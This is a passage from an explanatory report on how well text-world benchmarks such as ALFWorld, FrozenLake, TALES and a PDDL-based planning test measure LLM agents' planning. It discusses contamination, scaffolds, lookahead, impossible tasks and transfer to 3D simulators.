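Their TextFrozenLake, which hides the map, depends even more on learning. Wherever the agent could go right or down, a fall in one direction reveals that the other is safe. An ideal learner would therefore fall at most once per junction, and would first try the direction more likely to be safe. On the idealized lakes from earlier, with one safe route out of 20 and holes everywhere else, it would fall 1.9 times on average before its first crossing, and after that it would only have to repeat the same six moves.

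Holt and colleagues' case study follows their planner on one such board, whose safe route alternates right and down.

| Episode | Moves | Result | Quality of the last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | down | fell at (1, 0) | an even guess |
| 1 | right, down, down | fell at (2, 1) | an even guess |
| 2 | right, right | fell at (0, 2) | avoidable |
| 3 | right, down, right, right | fell at (1, 3) | about two to one against |
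| 4 | right, down, right, down, right, down | reached the goal | |

The agent could have avoided the fall in episode 2. It had crossed (1, 1) safely in the previous episode and knew that the tile below it was a hole, so the sensible next step was to return to (1, 1) and go right. The mistake was in record-keeping at least as much as in planning. Until its first success, the agent's notes listed only holes and didn't mark (1, 1) as safe, which helps explain why it didn't take that route.

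The notes later contained guesses as well. After a successful crossing in episode 7, the agent wrote down three holes that it had never stepped on. All three were correct, which was likely because nine in ten tiles were holes. On a board with fewer holes, the same habit would fill the notes with holes that don't exist, and the agent might then avoid a shorter route.

### What a model may have read before the test

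A held-out split protects a test only from the kind of training its designers anticipated. ALFWorld's 134 unseen games are new to an agent trained on the other 3,553, but the pretraining data of a language model may include them, because the games have been public since 2020. Researchers have since published transcripts of agents playing them, and Shinn and colleagues released their code, demonstrations and data. Holt and colleagues list using the unseen split as one of their precautions against contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. This does little to prevent contamination in a pretrained model, since both splits were available for download together.

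*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes several routes by which test items reach a model. The test's own files can end up in the pretraining text, blog posts and solution write-ups can reproduce its problems, and the examples used for fine-tuning can resemble it. Some developers also include test items deliberately to raise their scores. Contamination also comes in degrees. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study that rewrites the sentences of a commonsense test, cites a scale that runs from general information about a benchmark up to the test data with its answers. Applied to the two running examples, the scale looks like this:

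| What the model may already know | ALFWorld's 134 unseen games | A newly generated FrozenLake board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules and the usual goal | yes | yes, unless the designer changes them |
| The wording of commands and replies | yes, from published transcripts | yes |
| This particular world | possibly | no, if the board is large enough |
| A solution to this particular world | possibly | no |

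*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), a study of how models learn from examples in a prompt, cites a 2024 survey that found contamination levels between 1 and 45 percent across widely used benchmarks. That range is too wide to support a guess about ALFWorld. The study also cites evidence that models do better on tasks whose datasets came out before the model's training data was collected. Searching the training data would not settle whether ALFWorld is contaminated. According to *WinoWhat*, such a search needs access to all the data and can miss reworded copies.

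An ALFWorld agent that goes straight to the right cabinet may remember where the mug was, or it may have a good idea of where people keep mugs. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* names guessing likely locations, such as a desk, shelf or dresser for a desk lamp, as a key challenge of the benchmark. To tell memorization from common sense, an evaluator could edit the game file to move the mug from cabinet 3 to cabinet 5. The mug is equally plausible in either cabinet, so an agent that relied on common sense would search as efficiently as before. An agent that relied on a remembered transcript would open cabinet 3 first and take longer than it did in the original game. This test works in any game where an object could be in one of several similar places, and it requires no new rooms.

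New FrozenLake boards take less effort to make, but a board stops being new once someone publishes it. Holt and colleagues printed their case-study board in full, with its seed, hole positions and solution, so the answer could be in a later model's training data. Anyone who reuses their generator should pick unpublished seeds.

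## What the scores show about planning

In January 2026, Li, Yan and Mortazavi reported in *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* that Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, solved 97 percent of ALFWorld's 134 unseen games with one attempt per game. With the ReAct scaffold, the same model solved 61 percent. The difference of about 48 games is far too large to be luck.

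The higher score came from GiG (Graph-in-Graph), a scaffold that keeps a record outside the model of every object and place the agent has seen, and updates it after each observation. It also stores the sequence of states the agent has passed through, and adds a warning to the prompt if the agent returns to an earlier one. On ALFWorld, Li and colleagues left out GiG's other two parts, a one-step lookahead and a store of past successes. The lookahead needs to know what each action will do, and old successes transfer badly when the objects have moved. The parts they kept mostly provide memory, so the jump from 61 to 97 percent is better evidence about record-keeping than about planning. The published algorithm also lists the valid actions in the prompt. If the ReAct agent didn't receive that list, part of the gap comes from this difference in the interface.

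Later results with newer models are lower. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in October 2026, with ReAct and with its own scaffold. The scaffold predicts the game's reply to several possible commands before choosing one, and keeps written lessons from experience.

| Published | Model | Scaffold | Solved in one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
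| January 2026 | Qwen3-235B | ReAct | 61% |
| | Qwen3-235B | GiG | 97% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | GiG | 97% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GiG | 91% |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.4-mini | ReAct | 38.8% |
| | GPT-5.4-mini | predictions and lessons | 64.9% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | ReAct | 20.1% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | predictions and lessons | 65.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 14.9% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | predictions and lessons | 28.4% |

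The October models are small, and Lu and colleagues stopped each attempt after 30 commands instead of the usual 50. GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct scored well below the 57 percent that Yao and colleagues reported in 2022 for ReAct with a much older model, so a chart of ALFWorld scores by date would make models appear to have got worse.

GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct solved 38.8 percent of ALFWorld games on the first attempt and 48.5 percent within five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 91 percent, so it must have kept failing the same games. With predictions and lessons, its success rate rose from 64.9 to 92.5 percent over five attempts. A report could therefore correctly give this model's ALFWorld score as either 39 or 93 percent, depending on the agent setup and the number of attempts.

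Results for the largest models of late 2026 are scarce. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), an October study of models that process images as well as text, includes one ALFWorld episode by Claude Opus 5.5. The model had to turn on a lamp while holding an object, and it succeeded after eight rounds of writing code, the maximum allowed. One episode is too few to estimate a success rate, but it fits the view that current models can do such tasks easily.

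### Short chores and long adventures

TALES, a suite of text-adventure tests by Cui and colleagues, includes both ALFWorld and much longer games. In 2025 they ran 34 models on 122 games with a very short prompt, no worked examples and a limit of 100 commands. The table gives the best average score in each group of games for ordinary models and for models trained to reason at length before answering.

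| Group | Games | Average walkthrough (commands) | Best ordinary model | Best reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | 81.6 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | 82.3 | 80.1 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 | 9.5 | 13.4 |

Jericho is a collection of text adventures written for human players, and some need more than 500 commands. Only 57 percent of its points are reachable within 100 commands, so the best score of 13.4 percent is about a quarter of the reachable points.

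Plan length doesn't explain the other scores in the table. ScienceWorld's walkthroughs are seven times as long as ALFWorld's, yet the best ordinary model did better on ScienceWorld. ALFWorld gives no partial credit, and Cui and colleagues single out its one uninformative error message, "Nothing happens", as a source of difficulty. Some of ALFWorld's difficulty for a bare model therefore comes from its replies, and a longer plan can be easier to complete in an environment that gives more informative feedback.

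Newer models do better on the long games but still score low. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (July 2026) reports scores on six of the TALES adventures. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 43.8, Gemini 3 Pro 31.4 and GPT-5.2 26.9, and all three scored zero on one of the games, Reverb. These averages aren't comparable with the 13.4 above, because the six games are a small and possibly easier selection.

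In March 2026, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, led Microsoft's *tale suite* leaderboard with an overall score of 58.7 percent. Jericho supplies 54 of the suite's 122 games. If every game counts equally, an agent that solved all the other games and scored nothing on Jericho would get 56 percent, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well agents play long adventures like Jericho's.

*Zork*, the best known of these adventures, has had walkthroughs online for decades. *Playing With AI* (February 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.2 on the game, and none scored more than about 75 of the 350 points. Turning on their "thinking" modes made no difference. A game could end because the chatbot typed "I give up", so the scores partly measure persistence.

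Many failures in long games are memory failures. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 commercial adventure games from the 1980s, with up to 500 commands per run and the whole history in the prompt. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had just typed. In *Zork*, models misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. Models played each game with and without the official hint booklet, which helps distinguish agents that can't solve a puzzle from those that have the answer but still get lost.

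### Five abilities in one number

Success on an ALFWorld task requires several abilities, and a failure in any of them gives the same score of 0. Each ability has a control that can help isolate it.

| Ability | A failure in the mug game | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying the format | writing "grab the mug" | give the agent the exact commands to copy |
| Household knowledge | opening every drawer before the cabinets | rename everything, so that names give no clues |
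| Exploration | going back and forth between two countertops | count the different states the agent visits |
| Memory | reopening a cabinet it found empty | supply a record of what it has seen |
| Planning | putting the mug away before washing it | reveal the whole world and compare the plan with the shortest one |

To control for format, Cui and colleagues built a task called Simon Says. In its harder version, the agent receives a list of commands at the start and must type them back in order, with one point for each correct command and a restart after any mistake. This requires no planning because the list is the solution. Only nine of the 34 models scored high on the hardest setting. Scores on Simon Says correlated strongly with progress in the rest of the suite (r = 0.83). General model quality probably drives both, but a model that can't copy out a plan won't carry out one of its own,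 so we can't judge its planning from a low score elsewhere.

**Household knowledge.** *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested renaming across 474 games in which a model questions a program to discover a hidden answer. The basic games use abstract structures such as sets and graphs. A renamed version might present the same graph as a network of patients who infected one another, with the same correct solution. Renaming lowered success rates moderately but consistently. However, these stories gave no hint about the answer, whereas the word "mug" in ALFWorld suggests looking in a cabinet. A version of ALFWorld with random names for objects and receptacles would measure how much such hints help. The nearest existing evidence is the comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which guessing saved about a third of model calls in a household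 but very few among numbered rooms.

*DORA Explorer* (2026) measures exploration by counting the unique states that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, visits in each TALES environment. The model visited substantially more states with the paper's method for encouraging exploration than with ordinary prompting. The count shows whether an agent that failed had searched widely or kept returning to the same states. It is a poor goal in itself, because an agent that guesses the right cabinet first will visit fewer states than one that opens them all.

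GiG's tests in Robotouille, a kitchen simulation where the agent prepares dishes, come closer to isolating memory because the state is visible. Li and colleagues randomly added items to the text observations or removed them, as a faulty camera might. With this noise every five steps, ReAct fell from 74 to 62 percent, while GiG stayed at 93. ReAct's transcript keeps every false observation for the rest of the episode, but GiG's record replaces them with later observations.

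Fan and colleagues also tested whether models can discard information after a correction. The program gave a false answer to the model's second question, then reported the error on the next turn. This lowered success much more than renaming or irrelevant text did. ALFWorld never corrects its earlier feedback, so it doesn't test this form of memory.

A blind baseline, an agent that acts without reading the observations, tests whether a benchmark requires interaction. The version of BUTLER that acted without feedback was such a baseline for ALFWorld, and it solved no tasks. An agent that alternates between moving right and down could be one for generated FrozenLake boards.

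### Planning with nothing hidden

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) reports the most direct test of planning. The test removes hidden information, chance and unclear rules, so it mainly measures the ability to find a valid sequence of actions.

The benchmark has 50 tasks in five domains. Three are standard planning exercises: stacking blocks, carrying balls with a two-handed robot, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two, assigning network traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds, are new. Each task has a PDDL model that the agent never sees. The agent reads a plain-English description of the objects, the rules, the starting situation and the goal. Object names are random strings such as air_4f77ec, which makes it harder for the agent to recite a published solution.

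Forty tasks are solvable, and their shortest plans range from 2 to 63 actions. The researchers made the other ten impossible through small edits, such as removing the only truck in the destination city.

The study compared offline and online planning. Offline, the model writes a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable, and a program checks every step. Online, the agent works through tool calls, some of which only return information, such as the current state, while others change the world. The first action whose preconditions aren't met ends the episode. This is much harsher than ALFWorld, which replies "Nothing happens" and lets the agent continue. The limit on tool calls is three times the number of actions in the shortest plan, or 20 if that is larger.

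The evaluation covered four models, with six prompting strategies offline and three agent scaffolds online, for 1,800 episodes in total. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Offline, plain prompt | Offline, best strategy | Online, ReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
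| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o did best with chain of thought, in which it wrote out its reasoning before the plan. Differences between strategies are uncertain, because with 40 tasks a gain has to reach about 25 points to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Adding a critic to ReAct, or a version of Reflexion that learns within the episode, never raised its score.

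Most failures involved illegal moves. Offline, 89 percent of the failed plans contained an action whose preconditions weren't met. Legality and success are worth checking separately, because with the plain prompt 45 percent of Flash-Lite's plans were legal throughout but only 25 percent reached the goal.

Under the strict rule, even a low rate of illegal actions makes many plans fail. The solvable tasks need about 15 actions on average. If each action were legal with probability 0.94, independently of the others, a 15-step plan would have a 40 percent chance (0.94¹⁵) of containing no illegal action. At 0.983, the chance would be 77 percent. A difference of only about four illegal actions per hundred could therefore explain the gap between GPT-4o's online and offline results.

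### Why acting should have been at least as easy

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that the online version is never harder than the offline one, given enough budget. The proof constructs an agent:

1. It makes four information calls, which return the task summary, the objects, the rules for actions and the current state. It now knows everything the offline planner knows.
2. It runs the offline planner internally and gets a plan.
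3. It carries out the plan one action at a time. The world is deterministic, so every action has the effect the planner assumed.
4. It submits the result.

For a ten-action plan, this takes 4 + 10 + 1 = 15 of the 30 calls allowed. Every successful offline plan in the study would have fit within its call budget, so if a model does worse online, the cause must be the agent, not the environment.

The agents in the study behaved very differently from the one in the proof. They checked the current state before only 7.3 percent of their actions, and in 58 percent of the episodes that included any action, they never checked it. The researchers think the most likely cause of this difference is that agents commit to one action at a time before they have a full plan.

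The proof concerns the best agent anyone could build around a model. Under ReAct, the model produces one thought and one call per turn, so the lower online score could reflect the scaffold as much as the model's ability. A scaffold that made the model write its whole plan after the four information calls would test this, but the study didn't include one.

The argument is weaker for ALFWorld and for some versions of FrozenLake. It does apply to FrozenLake when the map is printed and the ice isn't slippery, so there an agent that moves one step at a time should do at least as well as one that writes out the whole route. In ALFWorld, an agent can't find out where the mug is through free queries, so an offline plan is a guess, and matching its success rate would not be an achievement. When the FrozenLake map is hidden, even a perfect agent may cross on only one in twenty first attempts, so both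 kinds of agent would score close to zero.

### Impossible tasks

The models were worst at noticing that a task couldn't be done. They recognized it in 32 of 360 episodes, or 8.9 percent, and 13 of the 22 offline cases came from one task in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 episodes, but an agent that almost never calls any task impossible will rarely make that mistake.

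ALFWorld and FrozenLake can't detect an agent's failure to recognize impossible tasks, because their designers guarantee that every task has a solution. An evaluator could easily test for this in FrozenLake by keeping some of the boards that `generate_random_map` discards because holes cut off the goal, and adding "no route exists" to the permitted answers.

### How far results from older models carry over

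GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the Gemini models from early 2025. The researchers also chose models without built-in reasoning, because the prompting strategies they tested were designed for such models. The success rates are therefore a poor estimate of what current models can do.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with newer models on 4,209 tool-use cases. In some, the model had to write a whole plan. In others, it received a partly finished run and had to predict the next one to three actions. A further 400 cases were unsolvable, 100 of each of four kinds. The last four columns show how often each model correctly refused.

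| Model | Whole plan correct | Next actions correct | Contradictory request | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |

Whole-plan accuracy more than tripled between GPT-4o and the newer models, so the 78 percent reported in October is probably far too low for a current reasoning model. Refusal of impossible tasks improved much less evenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than GPT-4o on all four kinds of impossible task, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on two. The warning about impossible tasks therefore applies to newer models better than the success rates do. Another language model graded these answers, so the scores are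 less reliable than those from a program that checks each step.

It is unclear whether the gap between offline and online planning persists in newer models. A reasoning model can write a long plan before its first action, as the agent in the proof does, so the gap may well shrink. The comparison by Sun and colleagues can't settle this. Their models were better at predicting the next few actions than at writing whole plans, but predicting two steps from a correct history is easier than acting alone until the task ends.

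### What the examples in the prompt contribute

Many ALFWorld scores come from prompts with worked examples, and ReAct's usual prompt uses examples of the same task type as the test game. For instance, an agent asked to put two pans on a table first sees a transcript of someone putting two objects in a given place.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested how much the examples in the prompt matter by changing them while keeping the games the same. In one variation, the example showed an agent putting away one object and the test game asked for two, so the model only had to repeat the procedure. In another, the example task included the entire test task. The study attributed ReAct's performance mostly to the similarity between the example and test tasks, and little of it to the thoughts written between commands. Giving the model guidance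 about later steps in those thoughts made its results worse.

ALFWorld makes this kind of copying easy, since up to 80 percent of the actions are the same from one transcript to the next. An example also gives the model both the exact wording of the commands and the order of the subgoals. A model that needs the example for the order is copying a plan, but it may be planning for itself if it needs only the wording. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by providing a list of command templates and an example from a different task type.

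Later results qualify the finding. Cui and colleagues included no examples in their prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75 percent on twelve ALFWorld games, and a reasoning model reached 83 percent. Strong models evidently no longer need a matching transcript, at least for short games. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also gave their ReAct agents no examples, and every model did worse with ReAct than when simply asked for a plan. Their tasks and their strict rule for illegal actions are quite different from ALFWorld's, but the result agrees with the 2024 finding that interleaved thoughts add little by themselves.

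### When looking ahead makes things worse

If a benchmark measures planning, an agent that simulates several moves before acting should score higher. Holt and colleagues conclude that such lookahead can even hurt unless the agent bases it on learned facts about its world. The ablation they cite varies only the depth and breadth of their own planner's search. The planner has facts in every version, so the ablation doesn't test lookahead without them. Their main results are better evidence. The table below shows how often each agent finished the game within 300 steps, averaged over three ALFWorld games.

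| | Without learned facts | With learned facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No lookahead | 12.6 (ReAct) | 10.3 (ReAct with facts) |
| Lookahead | 3.0 (Tree of Thoughts) | 21.2 (planner) |

Lookahead without facts, as in Tree of Thoughts, cut successes by three quarters. Facts without lookahead made little difference, and the two together did best. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because Tree of Thoughts differs from the planner in other ways too. RAP, another search method, averaged 12.5, about the same as ReAct.

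The FrozenLake results from Holt and colleagues suggest why searching further ahead may not improve an LLM's planning. When they asked the model to predict a step onto an unknown tile without any facts, it predicted that the tile was safe. On a lake where nine tiles in ten are holes, a search that relies on such predictions compares routes that all look safe, and looking further ahead adds more of these predictions. Tree of Thoughts used about 510 tokens per move when it looked one step ahead and 4,940 when it looked five ahead, but its rescaled return rose only from −52 to −51. Random moves scored −32, and the planner with facts scored 8 with around 4,000 tokens per move.

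Tree of Thoughts also lowered success for three of the four models in the October study, where the prompt described the entire task, so missing facts aren't the whole explanation. The models had to score their own unfinished plans, and a search guided by inaccurate scores discards good plans.

Lu and colleagues later tested an agent on ALFWorld that proposes a few commands, predicts the reply to each, and has the model give each prediction a penalty C between 0 and 100 for poor progress or risk. Each command then gets a weight proportional to exp(−C/10), so two commands with penalties of 20 and 40 would get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. A final call to the model takes these weights into account and chooses a command. The agent beat ReAct with all three models.

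Two competing methods that also predict outcomes had mixed results. ITP-I raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 38.8 to 50.0 percent but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 14.9 to 6.7 percent. WorldEvolver, which is designed to improve its predictions from experience, lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score to 24.6 percent. A low score for an agent that plans ahead can therefore mean that it planned carefully but from wrong predictions.

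### From text to a simulated room

Text scores also don't measure whether an agent can perceive, move and grasp well enough to carry out a plan, such as picking up a mug. ALFWorld can measure the effect of leaving this out because each text game has a matching task in a 3D simulator. In unseen rooms, Shridhar and colleagues' agent BUTLER scored 35 percent in text but 10 percent in the simulator. Errors in perception and navigation accounted for about 16 of the 25 points lost. BUTLER lost the other 9 even with perfect perception and navigation, partly because of physical limits that the text games leave out.

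That agent handled all six task types. The agents trained on one type each lost far more.

| Task type, unseen rooms | Text | Simulator, perfect perception and navigation | Simulator, own perception and navigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick & Place | 50% | 31% | 24% |
| Examine in Light | 39% | 12% | 0% |
| Clean & Place | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| Heat & Place | 83% | 60% | 16% |
| Cool & Place | 91% | 27% | 19% |
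| Pick Two & Place | 65% | 29% | 8% |
| One agent for all six | 35% | 26% | 10% |

The six specialists averaged 67 percent in text and 33 percent in the simulator with perfect perception. The researchers picked each specialist by its text score on these same games, which inflates the text scores by perhaps 16 points, but a large gap remains after correcting for this. Cool & Place was the easiest task in text and the second hardest in the simulator, so text scores don't reliably predict which chores would be difficult for a robot.

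Current models may show the same divide. In the October 2026 study of robot control, Claude Opus 5.5 turned on the lamp in ALFWorld in 81 seconds but failed to make a simulated humanoid find a couch and sit on it after 70 rounds of code and more than 15 minutes. These are single runs of different tasks, so they illustrate the divide but don't measure it.

### What text worlds are good for

One advantage of text worlds is their low cost. In the October 2026 planning study, an offline episode cost $0.007 on average at list prices and an online one $0.031, so all 1,800 episodes cost about $27. At the online price, an evaluator could run 2,500 new FrozenLake boards for less than $80 and estimate an agent's success rate to within two percentage points. With ALFWorld's 134 games, the margin of error is several times as large for success rates near 50%, and a test with physical robots would cost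 far more per attempt. Leading models are more expensive, but testing them in text is still much cheaper than testing with robots.

Plans can also be checked exactly. The program that validated the plans in the October study reports the first illegal step and the precondition it broke. The researchers could therefore establish that most failures were illegal moves and relatively few were legal plans that missed the goal. With a language model as the judge, this finding would have depended on how the model interpreted each plan.

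Evaluators can also change one detail of a task and leave everything else identical. For example, they can delete a truck, hide a map, rename a graph, insert a false observation or withhold a sentence. Most of the findings in this section came from comparing the original and changed versions. Such comparisons are rarely possible in a web browser or real office software, because pages change between runs and nobody has a complete list of the rules.

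Skills learned in text can also transfer to a 3D simulator, despite the losses in the table above. Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of BUTLER only in text and another only in the simulator, for 50,000 episodes each, then tested both in the simulator with perfect perception and navigation. In unseen rooms, the agent trained in text succeeded 34 percent of the time and the agent trained in the simulator 23 percent. In familiar rooms, the agent trained in text succeeded 27 percent of the time and the agent trained in the simulator 34 percent, which suggests that the latter had partly learned the particular rooms.
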